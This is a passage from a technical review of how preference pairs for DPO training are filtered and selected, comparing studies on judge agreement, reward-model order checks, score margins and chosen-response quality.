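The agreed pairs beat the sets of the same size by almost 4 points, which is about the margin of error for benchmarks of 805 and 500 prompts. Reversing the labels made the model worse than it was before training, so the order clearly matters. But random labels still improved the model by almost 4 points, so part of the benefit came from GPT-4o's text rather than the order.

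The evidence about failed pairs is indirect. ArmoRM's labels on the disputed pairs worked no better than random ones (54.7 against 54.6). Skywork's labels scored 56.4, but their whole lead comes from Arena-Hard, where the researchers did not correct the win rate for length. The model trained on Skywork's labels also wrote answers about 15% longer than the model trained on agreed pairs.

Training on filtered data didn't clearly beat training on all of it. With a Llama model as the AlpacaEval judge, the model trained on the agreed pairs scored 51.4, between those trained on the full sets labelled by Skywork (52.8) and ArmoRM (51.0). Filtering did achieve similar results with about 37% less data. Scores fell when more judges had to agree. Adding a third judge left 4,000 pairs and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 52.2 to 50.8, and adding a fourth left 3,000 and lowered it to 46.7. The smaller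 datasets may explain the decline.

### An order check on five public datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model built on Llama 3 8B to check whether the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one in five public preference datasets. It did in 70% to 80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and in a larger share of pairs in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easy to detect.

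These rates don't mean that 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong, since the reward model also makes mistakes and many HelpSteer pairs had nearly equal scores.

A high rate also didn't predict good training results. An 8B Llama model averaged 50.1 on 14 tests before preference training, 50.2 after training on the code dataset and 54.0 after training on TuluDPO. The code dataset had the right order but was too narrow. It raised the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its scores on many others.

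Djuhera and colleagues then combined the five datasets and filtered them. They kept a pair only if the reward model confirmed its order, the prompt was well written and not very easy, and the chosen response scored above a cut-off. They also removed duplicates. This left 170,000 pairs, compared with about 270,000 in TuluDPO. The results for the Llama model were mixed:

| Test | TuluDPO | First mix (170,000 pairs) | Final mix (190,000 pairs) |
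|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 tests | 54.0 | 54.2 | 56.0 |
| Truthfulness | 56.8 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| Following instructions | 80.4 | 79.4 | 81.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 67.2 | 65.6 | 69.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 22.7 | 21.2 | 23.6 |

The researchers suspected that the filters had removed too many requests for information and too many reasoning tasks. They added 17,000 maths and code pairs, then 3,000 pairs of the missing kinds. For those 3,000, they accepted prompts of only average quality. The final mix beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models they trained.

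Most of the 14 tests have answer keys, so the reward model's biases can't directly inflate scores on them. But the researchers revised the data mix after seeing scores on the same tests, and the order check was only one of their filters. They report that filtering by reward, prompt quality or task alone was not enough.

Kim and colleagues isolated the order check better, and their StackExchange filter made their reward model about 2 points more accurate.

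### Does a more accurate checker help?

In *COIG-P*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2025) used two checkers separately to filter Chinese preference pairs, removing those in which the rejected response scored higher. On pairs that people had verified, GPT-4o was right 86.7% of the time and a small reward model 69.7%. Yet models trained on the two filtered sets scored 5.28 and 5.26 out of 10 on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark. GPT-4o also graded the benchmark, which should, if anything, have favoured the model trained on GPT-4o's selection. Because the comparison is between two filters, it doesn't show whether either is better than no filtering.

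He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *AIR* when they used scores to set the labels. Llama 3.1 70B was less accurate than a Skywork reward model on RewardBench (84.0% against 94.3%), but the model trained on Llama's labels scored 1.4 points higher on average than the one trained on Skywork's.

Labelling with the judge's most likely score also produced better models than labelling with its expected score, by 1.4 points. This is surprising because expected scores order response pairs more accurately. One possible explanation is that tied whole-number scores produce no training pair, while expected scores order almost every near-tie and so may add more doubtful labels to the training data.

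### How large should the margin be?

Several experiments vary the margin between the chosen and rejected scores. In these experiments, the scores also determine which response is chosen, so the results show which scored pairs are useful for training, but not whether a judge can validate an order set by how the pairs were constructed.

He and colleagues trained an 8B Tülu 3 model with DPO. Responses came from that model and a varied pool of others, and Llama 3.1 70B scored them from 0 to 9. The researchers made three training sets of equal size, with pairs whose scores differed by 1, by 2 or 3, and by 4 or more. Gaps of 2 or 3 worked best and gaps of 4 or more worked worst. On average over benchmarks for chat, reasoning, maths and code, gaps of 2 or 3 beat a gap of 1 by 1.3 points and gaps of 4 or more by 5.4 points.

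The absolute scores mattered more than the margins. Among pairs with similar margins, training on those whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.4 points higher than training on those whose chosen response scored 6 or less. When the researchers added their selection rules one at a time, the rule for margins raised the average by 0.5 points and the rule for high scores raised it by 1.4.

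Wu and colleagues had 15 models write responses and eight models score them. They then trained a 7B model on response pairs from 1,000 prompts, each time setting a different minimum gap between the two responses' scores. Results on AlignBench generally improved as the minimum rose to 2.0, then gradually declined. A higher minimum also leaves fewer pairs, which could explain the decline even if wide gaps do no harm. GPT-4o was both one of the eight scorers and the benchmark's judge, so the test wasn't fully independent. The researchers used the 2.0 minimum for their full dataset, and two postgraduates approved 90.8% of a sample of 240 pairs.

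In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write 200 responses to each prompt, then scored the responses with ArmoRM. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained each model on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven levels.

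In most cases, the best pairing had a chosen response that scored two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected one that scored two below. With this pairing, Llama 3 8B Instruct won 48.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, about 3 points more than with pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. When the rejected response scored one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.6%. No pairing made a model worse than it was before training.

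The best choice of rejected response was only slightly less extreme than the lowest-scoring one, since the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores is on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. Training on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best models, which suggests overfitting. *Apertus 1.5* used that kind of selection, but on responses from 24 different models, so the same problem may not arise.

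The exact position of the rejected response may not matter much. To use less compute, Xiao and colleagues took the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected one. That response is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, yet pairing it with the best of 400 reached 49.1%. Pairing the highest and lowest of 400 reached 42.0%.

### The quality of the chosen response

Widening the margin often means choosing a better response as well as rejecting a worse one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They used a Skywork reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. They then took the same Tülu 3 model as He and colleagues and trained it on different combinations of chosen and rejected responses. The model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval before this training.

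| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| best | worst | 36.5 |
| best | low | 34.5 |
| best | medium | 34.2 |
| best | high | 33.6 |
| high | worst | 30.9 |
| medium | worst | 26.7 |
| low | worst | 25.8 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. In a second experiment with tighter controls, raising the chosen responses' average reward by one point added 2.3 to 4.0 benchmark points when the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed about the same. Widening that gap by one point with the same chosen responses added 0.3 to 0.9.

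The rejected responses added little to the model's score. When Pan and colleagues trained it only to imitate the best responses, it scored 35.8, compared with 36.5 for DPO, which also uses the rejected ones.

They also give a mathematical reason. If DPO training reaches its ideal end point, and the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently, then for each possible response:

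new probability ∝ old probability × (frequency among chosen / frequency among rejected)^(1/β)

The setting β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. If β is 1 and the rejected responses are typical of the model's own output, the old probability and the frequency among rejected responses cancel out, and the model ends up writing responses like the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become.

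That conclusion seems too strong. β is often between 0.03 and 0.1, which raises the ratio to a power of at least 10. Training can therefore exaggerate the difference between the two groups, as it did in Geng and colleagues' headings experiment. They also improved a model slightly by training it to prefer its own responses to a weaker model's, although it couldn't learn anything from imitating itself.

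Yin and Shi also argue that absolute quality matters more than a large gap. In one test, they kept GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones but took the rejected ones from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The average gap widened from 1.2 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale, but the AlpacaEval score barely changed, from 52.2 to 52.4. When the Llama model wrote both responses, the score fell to 43.3.

Their case against wide gaps rests on a test of 500 math problems. The model solved 19.6% before training, 21.4% after training on the narrow-gap pairs, and 16.8% after training on the wide-gap pairs, which used the small model's responses as the rejected ones. The 23-problem difference between the two datasets is just within the margin of error. After training on a wide-gap sample of UltraFeedback, the model solved only 12.8%, but that sample also had different prompts and responses written by different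 models.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies disagree most about how much the rejected response matters. Xiao and colleagues found that replacing it while keeping the chosen response at the same level changed the AlpacaEval score by almost 14 points, whereas Pan and colleagues found a change of no more than 3 points.

These results are most likely explained by who wrote the responses. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the model trained on its own responses, so it had little to gain from imitating them and had to learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected ones. Pan and colleagues used responses from other models, and imitating the best of them was enough to raise the score from 12.7 to 35.8. GPT-4o's responses probably helped Gemma in the same way, since Gemma improved even with random labels. A direct test would compare both kinds of responses at the same margins.

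Differences in scale also make the results look more contradictory than they are. If one model's responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, a margin of four standard deviations is only 2.4 points, which He and colleagues would call moderate. In their mixed pool, a margin of 4 or more points may often mean that a weak model failed completely, and a competent model learns very little from such a pair.

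Differences in the evaluation tasks explain some of the remaining difference in results. Xiao and colleagues compared their 21 pairings only on AlpacaEval, while He and colleagues averaged over several kinds of task. Yin and Shi found that a wide-gap dataset can look as good as a narrow-gap one in chat but worse in maths. The choice of scorer probably matters less. He and colleagues got consistent results with a Qwen judge, and Xiao and colleagues' cheaper method also worked with a Skywork reward model.

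### When a correct order is not enough

Data can pass the ordering test and still train a worse model. He et al. built three datasets, each with equal shares of responses from the model being trained and from other models. When both sources supplied chosen and rejected responses, the model averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. When its own high-scoring responses were always chosen and other models' low-scoring ones always rejected, it averaged 23.4. When the sources were swapped, it averaged 15.9, down from 16.9 before training.

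The researchers suspect that the model learned to recognise the source of a response instead of its quality. An ordering test wouldn't detect this, because the chosen responses did score higher. The risk may be greatest when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, as in many datasets where the way the pairs are built determines which response is preferred.

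This effect does not always occur. Pan and colleagues also used other models' best responses as the chosen ones and the trained model's own as the rejected ones, but they generated new rejected responses during training. Their model's AlpacaEval score rose to 37.6.

### What filtering throws away

Removing every pair that fails the ordering test gets rid of wrong labels, but also of correct labels that the judge got wrong. Suppose a judge confirms 95% of correct labels when the difference is obvious and 65% when it is subtle, and also confirms 40% of wrong labels. Here is what happens to 1,000 invented pairs:

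| | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, obvious difference | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| Correct label, subtle difference | 300 | 105 | 195 |
| Wrong label | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Removing 195 pairs lowers the share of wrong labels from 10% to 5%. But 135 of those pairs had correct labels, and the dataset loses about a third of its subtle pairs.

Whether discarding pairs improves the model depends partly on how much the lost data would have helped. In Yin and Shi's experiment, using a smaller set instead of all pairs lowered the score by 4.3 points with Skywork's labels, and choosing the pairs by agreement recovered 3.7 of those points. With a larger dataset, having fewer pairs would probably matter less, but wrong labels would still do harm.

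Whether data that passes the check trains better models also depends on how much a model learns from subtle pairs, and the evidence on this is mixed. He and colleagues found that pairs one point apart trained models almost as well as pairs with the best margins. They also got better results from prompts where different models' responses scored similarly than from prompts where the scores varied widely. But Xiao and colleagues found that small margins worked badly, and the labels on Yin and Shi's disputed pairs were hardly better than random.

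In all these experiments, a small difference in scores also made the label doubtful. But when an error has been planted in one response, the label can be certain even if the judge gives both responses nearly the same score. If the judge fails to detect a changed digit or a missing condition, filtering removes the pairs that could train the model to avoid that error. The trained model may then be weakest on the errors the judge fails to detect.

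For data whose order is set by construction, it is probably better to keep ties and remove only pairs where the judge prefers the rejected response in both presentation orders. If the makers planted an error, they can also check for it directly. In the shoe shop example, a program can confirm that "30 days" became "90 days", and the pair can stay in the dataset even if the judge scores both answers the same.
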